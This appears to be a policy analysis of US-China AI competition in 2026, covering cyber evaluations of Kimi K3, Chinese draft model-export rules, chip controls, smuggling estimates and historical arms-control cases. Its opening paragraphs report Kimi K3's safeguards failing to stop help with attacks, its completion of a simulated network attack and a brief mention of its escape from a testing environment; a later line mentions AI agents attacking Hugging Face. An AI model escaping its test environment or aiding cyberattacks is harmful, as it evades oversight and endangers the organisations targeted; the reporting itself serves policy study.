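Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly after its July launch, focusing on hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and set a record for open-weight models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

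The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed the attack. Four closed models had done the same in earlier evaluations, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the network had no defenders and that setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, but the safeguards failed regardless of how realistic the network was. Kimi K3's escape from an AISI testing environment in August was a separate incident.

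These tests have a political background. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules and wants foreigners to buy American AI. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance. AISI has less commercial interest, and it has also reported a result unfavourable to American companies, finding that the best open-weight models were catching up with closed ones on hacking in 2026. Clark (2026) publicised that finding in *Import AI 465*, though he co-founded Anthropic, which would gain from restrictions on open models.

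Chinese evaluators have different interests, but they have found some of the same problems. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. That result would be hard to dismiss as American propaganda. ChinAI (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has begun a 2026 round of safety evaluations, for which companies register. A company that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register, so the results may make the industry look safer than it is.

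Concordia AI, which published its latest annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July 2026, also runs a platform that tests frontier models. The platform's tests in the first quarter of 2026 found better safeguards against misuse but little progress on loss of control. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI's warnings are more credible because it works closely with Chinese institutions and co-wrote the Shanghai framework, so any bias would probably be in those institutions' favor.

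The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on their safety practices. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range. So did Meta and xAI, which suggests that the experts were not simply marking down Chinese companies. Since companies get credit for publishing policies, DeepSeek's new policy would probably improve its grade before anyone knew whether the company was following it.

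### A model that nobody can recall

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company has trained a dangerous model. If it alone withholds the weights, it loses 10 in business, 6 to Chinese rivals and 4 to foreign ones. If it publishes them, the expected damage to the world is 40, but the company bears only 2 of this, through lawsuits or trouble with regulators. The company is therefore 8 better off publishing, and it would take a promised reward or threatened penalty of more than 8 to change its mind.

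If every Chinese company had to withhold such models, each would lose only the 4 that went to foreign rivals. A reward or penalty of just over 2 would then be enough. Companies that would never withhold a model alone might therefore accept a rule that applied to all of them. An agreement that also covered American open-weight models would reduce the remaining loss, but the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish them.

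Even then, somebody has to recognise the danger before release, because a developer cannot withdraw open weights if its tests missed something. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues that developers should publish a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. This in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is harder for Chinese companies than for American ones because publishing models is central to how Chinese companies compete and thorough tests use up scarce compute.

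A company can release the weights of a smaller or older model and sell access to its best one, as Alibaba now seems to be doing. This keeps some of the goodwill that open release brings and lets the developer keep control of its most dangerous system. But to use the best model, customers abroad would have to send their data to a Chinese company, which many of them chose open weights to avoid.

### Beijing's draft rules on exporting models

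In June and July 2026, the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted the kind of influence Washington has over the release of models like Mythos. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the strongest future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

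The ministry published a draft on 16 October. It would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The largest Chinese models have used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did in October, including Kimi K3.
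- It ranks among the world's ten best on some measure, which could be performance, safety or even how often people use it.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. If that is right, the draft would cover far fewer models. It would also ban the export of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure or government systems.

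The draft would not end open release. It leaves out technology that is already public, and the ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. Xi urged the World AI Conference in July to encourage open source. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the scope of the rules was still unsettled five days later, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

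The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) put more emphasis on stopping core technology from leaving the country. The conditions for large models fit this second aim better, because they can cover a popular model that is harmless and miss a small one that is good at hacking. Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 was risky enough to delay, though none of the company's models had two trillion parameters in October. The ban on attack tools is closer to a safety rule.

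The draft export controls would change what companies gain from open release. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that foreign customers could still use many Chinese models through websites and apps without an export licence. A company that kept its best model closed could therefore earn money abroad with less paperwork than one that released it openly. In the short term, though, the draft may encourage open release, since companies have a reason to publish large models before the final rules apply, according to ChinaTalk.

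### Could companies move before governments?

American and Chinese developers already worry about similar dangers and could agree on some precautions without a treaty. They could use the same tests for hacking and biological weapons, or warn each other's security teams before releasing a model that finds new flaws in widely used software. Shared thresholds would also fix the weakness in DeepSeek's tiers, because one company's careless release would no longer loosen the standard for the others.

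The United States could reward companies directly for safety work. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes to let any model into the American market, including Chinese open-weight models, if it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, so it has something to gain. Chinese companies also badly want Washington to take them off its trade blacklists, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Either reward would go to the company that does the safety work, and Washington could withdraw it more easily than it could recover a shipment of chips. But the threat of losing the American market would do little to stop a company from publishing its weights elsewhere, and market access would work as a reward only if officials did not fail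 Chinese models for commercial reasons.

Mistrust between the companies is a serious obstacle. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Anthropic is unlikely to show its safety methods to companies it accuses of copying its models.

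The Chinese state also limits what companies can promise. Manus, a Chinese start-up that develops AI agents, had moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities still forced the two companies to undo the deal. A company with so little freedom could not credibly promise an American rival that it would slow down for years, particularly if Beijing wanted it to catch up. China Media Project argues more broadly that the Party's aims for AI severely constrain companies and scientists.

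The companies' attitudes still matter, because the government depends on them to carry out its rules. Beijing can order DeepSeek to withhold a model, but for now it would have to rely largely on DeepSeek's tests to know whether the model was dangerous.

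## What US pressure has achieved so far

American pressure can limit what Chinese companies are able to build, and it can change what the Chinese government chooses to do. People often confuse these effects, but either can occur without the other. For example, a laboratory that loses half its chips may train a weaker model even though Beijing has conceded nothing. The export controls have clearly cut China's computing power, though probably by less than the raw numbers suggest. Chinese concessions on AI safety that resulted from the controls are much harder to find.

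### From the 2022 rules to the data-centre rule

Early American controls targeted particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019, or chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of all chips above certain levels of performance. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied, and the department tightened the rules in October 2023. The Biden administration widened its limits on chip technology and equipment in December 2024. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

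The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and in July it relented. In January 2026 it opened a legal route for exporting the more powerful H200 to China, while Congress was considering limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these as mixed signals about US aims.

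The rule of 16 November 2026 covers rented chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later rents them out above the limit. Operators who were doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

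The limit is low enough to prevent large training runs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need about two years to match the computation used to train the largest Chinese models so far, and ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Beijing's draft export rules. A Chinese company could rent 750 chips in each of several places, but the rule counts data centres that share a workload together, so splitting the chips up would help the company serve customers more than train a new model.

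A less noticed part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could previously check a Chinese design and make the chip if it was too weak to fall under the controls. Now it must presume that an affected customer's advanced chips need a licence. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters story, says TSMC has halted such orders at 16 nanometres and below. That generally leaves these customers with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, while most leading AI chips need 7 nanometres or smaller. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until the rule took effect.

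The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Beijing had published its own draft control on weights a month earlier.

### How much compute China has anyway

Chinese companies can buy American chips legally or smuggle them in, buy Chinese chips, or rent chips in other countries. Analysts total these chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two.

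Legal purchases have been far smaller than US rules allowed. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the January rule allowed sales equal to 900,000 H200s. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. The US government had approved many more, so Beijing probably caused much of the shortfall.

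Nobody outside China knows how many AI chips Huawei makes. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, recorded in October 2025, Chris McGuire said the Commerce Department put that year's output at 200,000, while others claimed millions. Output depends on how many usable chips the production line yields, how many survive packaging, and how much capacity Huawei keeps for smartphones, which take more than 50 million chips a year. McGuire leaned towards the Commerce Department's figure. He also said China's AI chips were no longer made at TSMC, but the Reuters report contradicts this for at least some designers. Estimates based only on Chinese factories may therefore have missed part of the supply.

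The quality of Chinese chips is easier to judge, because Huawei publishes its plans. Its best chip in 2025 roughly matched the H100 on paper and probably did worse in practice, and McGuire concluded from the company's roadmap that it would not have a better one until the end of 2027. Nvidia plans to release a chip in the third quarter of 2027 that is 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Much of this gap is due to the controls on chipmaking machines, which make it costly for China to produce chips in bulk, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese developers also prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones has too many bugs.

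The most careful study of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025, equal to about 282,000 H100s. It assumed that investigators catch roughly a quarter of the traffic, allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers in China by what each probably sells and got 700,000.

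The range is wide because the detection rate is very hard to know, and Epoch AI chose its figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range also depends heavily on one disputed case. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000. Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in late 2025, but Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, two-fifths of the list would have to be removed. Epoch AI allows for this by letting Megaspeed's share in its model fall to zero.

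| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | Not given |

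The first three estimates are not fully independent. CNAS (2025) worked partly from 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's model of the dealers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, used its own model and got a much higher estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides that figure by the power each chip draws to get 1.5 to 2.1 million chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes servers and cooling, which can double the power needed per chip, the total would be nearer one million. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips, so readers cannot check either total.

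Trade records provide some separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling has continued despite several prosecutions. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and South-East Asia.

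Renting compute was mostly legal until November and left fewer traces. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China owns less than 5 per cent as much compute as the US, and that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase the compute available to China by over 60 per cent. ChinaTalk's October figures imply a larger increase, with about a million H100-equivalents inside China and almost another million abroad.

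These estimates do not agree well. Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips is about a third of its total for China, which implies almost 2 million H100-equivalents inside the country by the end of 2025, about twice ChinaTalk's figure ten months later. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Combining Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's totals puts that share above 80 per cent. Using Epoch AI's larger domestic total instead gives about 57 per cent, which is closer to Grunewald's estimate. On any of these figures, the United States has at least ten times as much compute as China can use, and China gets a large part of its compute in ways that the controls were meant to stop or now restrict.

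### From compute to capability

The gap between US and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind. The chip controls still appear to matter to Chinese developers. David Feith of the Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint. These leaders also have a motive to say this, because it excuses slow progress and encourages the government to help.

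But the controls created only part of the gap in compute. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that the problem was money as well as chips. He put OpenAI's valuation at nearly $800 billion in May and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Even without controls, those companies could not have bought nearly as many chips as their American rivals.

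The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that a sixteenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about thirteen months, which distillation cuts in half. If American companies would have had a fourfold advantage through money alone, the controls supplied the other two doublings and, by this rough calculation, would account for a little over three months of today's lead. If money alone would have produced an eightfold advantage, the controls would account for about half that. The fourfold and eightfold figures are guesses, because nobody can observe a China that had free access to chips after 2022.

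The November rule could add to the effect. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad and found no substitute, the American advantage would double, adding about another three months before accounting for distillation. That is an upper limit, since companies may get licences or rent chips inside the United States.

### What Beijing did in return

The table lists the main American moves since 2023 alongside what China did afterwards. The order of events does not prove that the American moves caused China's actions.

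| American move | What followed from China |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip controls | Xi agreed to AI talks in November 2023 and to the Lima promise on nuclear weapons a year later |
| December 2024: wider limits on chip technology and equipment | A ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025: global tariffs and H20 licences | Controls on seven rare earths |
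| Autumn 2025: a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Wider rare-earth controls, then a truce in which Washington suspended its rule |
| December 2025: permission to sell H200s | Advice to companies to hold off buying; agreement in May 2026 to new AI talks |
| November 2026: the data-centre rule | A threat of countermeasures, then a short extension of the minerals truce |

China's only clear commitment on AI in the table is the one it made in Lima. That commitment came thirteen months after the most recent new chip controls and required Beijing to give up very little. China has usually responded to new US controls by restricting something that American companies need.

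The most successful use of pressure in this dispute may have been China's. In October 2025 McGuire argued on ChinaTalk that the United States had "escalation dominance" in a trade war, meaning it could always raise the stakes further than China could. That same month Beijing broadened its restrictions on rare earths, and by November Washington had suspended the subsidiaries rule, a US technology control, for a year. Bloomberg's reporters later wrote that China's export controls had helped make Washington back down. China suspended its own measures too, so neither side simply gave in.

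Beijing has also tried to depend less on the United States. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it has taken only a small fraction of the H200s it could have bought. US export controls helped cause this change in Chinese conduct. The change weakens later pressure, because Washington can't threaten to withhold chips that Beijing has already told its companies to refuse.

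The events of November 2026 tested whether China would retaliate again. On the 17th, its commerce ministry said the new rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, in place since the truce, expire on 27 November. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. Letting the ban return would therefore have hurt American makers of chips and weapons.

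On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports from the 28th to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension also keeps stricter checks on graphite on hold. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a commerce ministry institute called it "continued goodwill and flexibility". The goodwill was limited, since the extension lasts only two months after a suspension of a year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing and a ban on supplying the American military remain in place.

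China has so far not retaliated against a serious new control, which suggests that retaliation is less automatic than critics of pressure feared. But Beijing kept the option to retaliate and moved the deadline to shortly after the wider trade truce ends on 10 January. It offered nothing on AI in return for relief from the control. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, so the next dispute may well be about trade.

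### Mythos and the state security minister

Both camps cite the revival of talks in spring 2026 as evidence for their view. Advocates of pressure argue that Beijing agreed to talk because Anthropic's Mythos showed China what it means to be behind. Their critics argue that the talks resumed because both governments saw a common danger, and that Washington had made no new threat.

Some evidence favours the first reading. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of some top laboratories had said they might never catch up. McGuire's strategy depends on Chinese leaders losing hope like this. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical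 information infrastructure, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This is good evidence that a senior Chinese official sees American AI as a threat, which is the first step in McGuire's argument.

According to the report, Chen called for a comprehensive strengthening of China's AI security, but he did not ask for a limit on such models that would also bind China. A minister who fears a foreign weapon could want an agreement, better defences or a weapon of his own, and Chen's article mentions only defences. His views are also an imperfect guide to those of the rest of the government, since a security minister's job is to look for foreign threats.

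It is also doubtful that Beijing changed its position. Xi had seemed to want an emergency channel since 2023, while the Trump administration took little interest until Mythos appeared. If China had been willing to discuss a channel all along, the main effect of Mythos was to make Washington willing too. But the Chinese delegates in Geneva had dismissed the danger, so Mythos may have made them take it more seriously as well.

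Later events suggest that American capability made China want both to talk and to catch up. By September the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is useful if foreign agents can break into your networks. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories kept building stronger models. Tencent and Moonshot decided to remove some hacking skills from their models before release. This is evidence against a simple race for cyberweapons, but it is weak evidence about the models the companies keep for themselves. Neither the channel nor the removal of hacking skills amounts to accepting a limit on capability.

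It is hard to credit US policy with Mythos, because a company built the model and nobody in Washington used it to demand anything from China. Some of the credit belongs to the controls only if Chinese companies would have built something similar by then without them.

### Three days before Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks on the day the data-centre rule took effect, three days after it came out. He also broke with custom by welcoming Trump at the airport. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, another Bloomberg story, explains the warmth as an attempt to stop further chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was its best chance of doing so.

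On this view, pressure did make Xi friendlier, but he wanted fewer controls, and AI safety was a pleasant subject for him and Trump to agree on. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's official account did not mention the chip rules. Xi had already used his main phrase, that AI should remain under human control, in July, four months before the rule. Trump and Xi had also agreed on AI talks in May and an incident channel in September. Beijing was already moving in this direction, so the rule is not needed to explain what it said in November.

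Bessent reported from Shenzhen a Chinese promise on military AI, which may have been new. It would be the quickest Chinese concession after any American control, coming three days after a rule about data centres. However, China has not confirmed the promise in his terms, and it binds the United States as well as China. The two governments are also unlikely to have worked it out that quickly because of the rule.

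The United States was also in a poor position to use the rule as leverage. The rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks. He could have offered to soften it in exchange for something on AI safety, but no report suggests that he did. HeadTopics says that Trump had put off tougher limits before the trip, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the limits would ease with time and that a concession on AI wouldn't make them ease any sooner.

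So the new controls did not prevent cooperation in words. It is less clear whether they delayed anything, because no record has appeared of the AI session planned for 27 November.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, a word he coined for trying to make someone act or stop what they are already doing. A government that wants to deter can state its threat and wait, and it has succeeded if nothing happens. To compel, it has to set a deadline, say how much compliance is enough, and convince the other side that the pain will stop once it complies. Giving way to compellence is also more embarrassing, because a country that changes course under a threat does so in public, while one that has been deterred can claim it never meant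 to attack.

Asking China to slow its AI development is compellence, since its companies are already racing. The American controls have few of the features Schelling thought necessary for compellence. They set China no deadline for safer AI and no standard it could meet, and Washington has not promised to lift them if Chinese companies behave well. They are closer to denial, an attempt to keep a rival weak whatever it decides. China's rare-earth controls fit his description much better, because they hurt quickly and Washington knew which of its own rules to suspend.

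Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why even a well-designed threat may extract little from China. A country that expects more conflicts with the same rival worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute and invite further demands, so it will endure considerable harm before it concedes. An ally expects fewer such disputes and can concede more. Yet governments are most willing to sanction adversaries, the countries that will concede least, because hurting an adversary is useful even if it never complies.

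According to Drezner, pressure on an adversary can still win a modest concession if it hurts the target far more than the sender. For AI, this suggests that China may accept safeguards more readily than limits on capability. Keeping a model from helping terrorists gives the United States no advantage in a later dispute, so Beijing could agree to it without much fear. Slowing China's best laboratories would leave it weaker in every later dispute, so Drezner would expect Beijing to resist that most.

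Estimates of how often sanctions work vary widely. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, scored each case on how far the target did what the sender wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. The third edition (2007) counted 34 per cent of 204 cases as at least partly successful, including about half of the cases that sought only a modest change in policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only 5. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded.

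These rates are also biased downward, because lists of sanctions leave out many threats that worked. Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. Forty targets give in at once, and 12 of the other 60 give in after the government imposes sanctions. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 20 per cent, although threats and sanctions together worked in 52 of the 100 disputes. Drezner made this point in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), where he found that many targets of American economic pressure conceded before any sanctions began.

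US pressure could have had hidden successes in AI as well. If Beijing quietly told a company to withhold a model because it feared that Congress would pass the MATCH Act, the decision would not appear on any list of sanctions. The same bias hides the successes of Chinese pressure, and Trump's decision to put off tougher chip limits before Shenzhen might be one of them.

### How much can so few cases show?

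Four rounds of chip controls between October 2022 and April 2025 are old enough to judge, and none of them led to a clear Chinese concession on AI safety. Four failures in a row would happen 24 per cent of the time if each round had a 30 per cent chance of winning a concession, and 81 per cent of the time if each had a 5 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking these two estimates equally likely should now give the 30 per cent estimate about a 23 per cent chance of being right. The failures are meaningful evidence against that estimate but far from enough to refute it, and a reader who counts Lima as a concession would shift towards it instead.

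Even this calculation assumes that each round was an attempt to win such a concession. If Washington only wanted to slow China's progress, as seems more likely, the controls would probably have produced no concession on either theory. We could then learn almost nothing from their failure to produce one about what a threat tied to AI safety could achieve, and neither critics nor advocates of pressure could cite the controls as evidence for their view.

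No comparison country can settle the matter either, so the closest substitute is to compare periods in China's own record. There was more AI diplomacy in the first nine months of 2026, when Washington was allowing H200 sales and had suspended the subsidiaries rule, than in any earlier period. This doesn't prove that relief works, because in the same months Mythos appeared, Trump changed his mind about talking, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Any of these could explain the talks better than the H200 sales, since China mostly declined to buy the chips.

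A control with a stated demand would be a better test of whether pressure works. Washington could announce, for instance, that data centres may keep serving a Chinese company after 17 February if the company submits its strongest models, before releasing them, to agreed tests for hacking and loss of control. If companies accepted and Beijing let them, that would be the first clear success for pressure on AI safety. If Beijing forbade them, that would be the first evidence from an actual attempt that this kind of pressure fails.

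## When China has accepted limits on dangerous technologies before

In earlier disputes over missiles, nuclear trade and hacking, American officials made specific demands, which the chip controls lack, and attached penalties or rewards to them. China has also stopped nuclear testing and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, under pressure from many countries. The cases differ in what China gave up, what other countries threatened and offered, what Chinese leaders wanted anyway, and how well China kept its commitments.

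### Missile sales, 1987 to 2002

Chinese arms companies had a strong reason to export in the 1980s, because the government had cut the armed forces by more than a quarter and was buying fewer weapons. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe three neglected research academies that each designed a ballistic missile to sell abroad for hard currency. When the Foreign Ministry worried about the diplomatic consequences, officials at one arms exporter replied that raising money for China's modernisation was "a glorious mission that should claim precedence over all others". A limit on sales would reduce these companies' income without taking any weapons away from the Chinese army.

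In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped relaxing its controls on technology sales to China because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. China did not admit the sale, although American satellites had photographed the missiles on Chinese ships. The following March China privately promised to stop the sales, and the administration resumed relaxing the controls. China then helped Iran build its own version of the Silkworm.

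Much the same happened with ballistic missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a set of voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry half a tonne at least 300 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions on China in 1991 and lifted them after China promised to observe the guidelines. In November 1992 China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a report for Congress. The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993 and lifted them after China promised again in October 1994 to observe the guidelines.

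The Clinton administration took until 2000 to decide officially that Pakistan had received complete missiles. It then waived the penalties in return for another promise from China, and agreed to resume considering licences for satellite exports. Within months, a Chinese company had reportedly made 12 deliveries of missile parts to Pakistan. In September 2001 the Bush administration blocked the satellite exports again.

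Chinese companies got round the promises partly by following their exact wording. China accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the controlled parts. One Chinese missile, the M-7, flies only 180 kilometres, so Beijing could say that helping Iran build it broke no promise, even if the same equipment was useful for longer-range missiles. American pressure still had some effect. Gill and Medeiros think it probably kept complete M-9 and M-11 missiles out of Iran, and Kan describes a shift from selling hardware to giving technical help. But that help left Iran and Pakistan better able to build missiles without China.

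In *Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in getting China to gradually recognise that proliferation is dangerous, and then to change its behaviour. The record partly supports this. China published its missile export rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising them, and by 2006 several sanctioned companies were asking for American training in export control. Yet one of those companies, Norinco, tried to sell arms to Libya in 2011 despite UN sanctions. The United States also penalised the trader Li Fangwei or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile sales to Iran, and China did not arrest him.

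This history counts against McGuire's claim that China would keep an AI agreement because superior American models would expose any cheating. American intelligence repeatedly exposed China's missile sales, but the sales continued. McGuire could fairly reply that the penalties were small and that Washington kept waiving them.

### The promise about Iran, 1997

In the 1990s the United States also wanted China to end its nuclear trade with Iran. China considered the trade legal, because Iran had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors had found no violation. American officials worried most about two planned projects: a pair of 300-megawatt power reactors and a plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

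The United States could offer China civil nuclear trade. The two countries had signed an agreement on such trade in 1985, but it had never taken effect, because Congress first required the president to certify that China was not helping others build nuclear weapons. Washington could also threaten China after a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for centrifuges. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. The next year it published rules on nuclear exports and joined a committee of nuclear suppliers. On the day Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin met in Washington in October 1997, China gave a written assurance that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Clinton signed the certification in January 1998.

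It looks as if the United States bought the promise with reactors, but Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros otherwise. China's nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the agreement, since it could already get technology from France, Russia and Canada. The leaders' main reason was to improve relations with Washington, eight years after the killings around Tiananmen Square had isolated them. The valuable part of the American offer was therefore the summit and what it meant for China's position. (The trade that Clinton opened later included the Westinghouse reactors that opponents of cooperation cite as a warning.)

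China kept the promise better for large projects than for small shipments. It did not resume building the reactors or the hexafluoride plant, though Iran finished the plant itself using Chinese designs. By 2001 American intelligence agencies had stopped reporting that the pledge appeared to be holding. In 2003 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that Chinese firms might be "backing away" from it, and in 2007 a company in Dalian supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite and special steel. This may be because Beijing decides whether to build a reactor abroad but may not know about every small shipment. Ignorance explains only part of the failure, however, since Kan also records testimony that the government knew about some sensitive sales.

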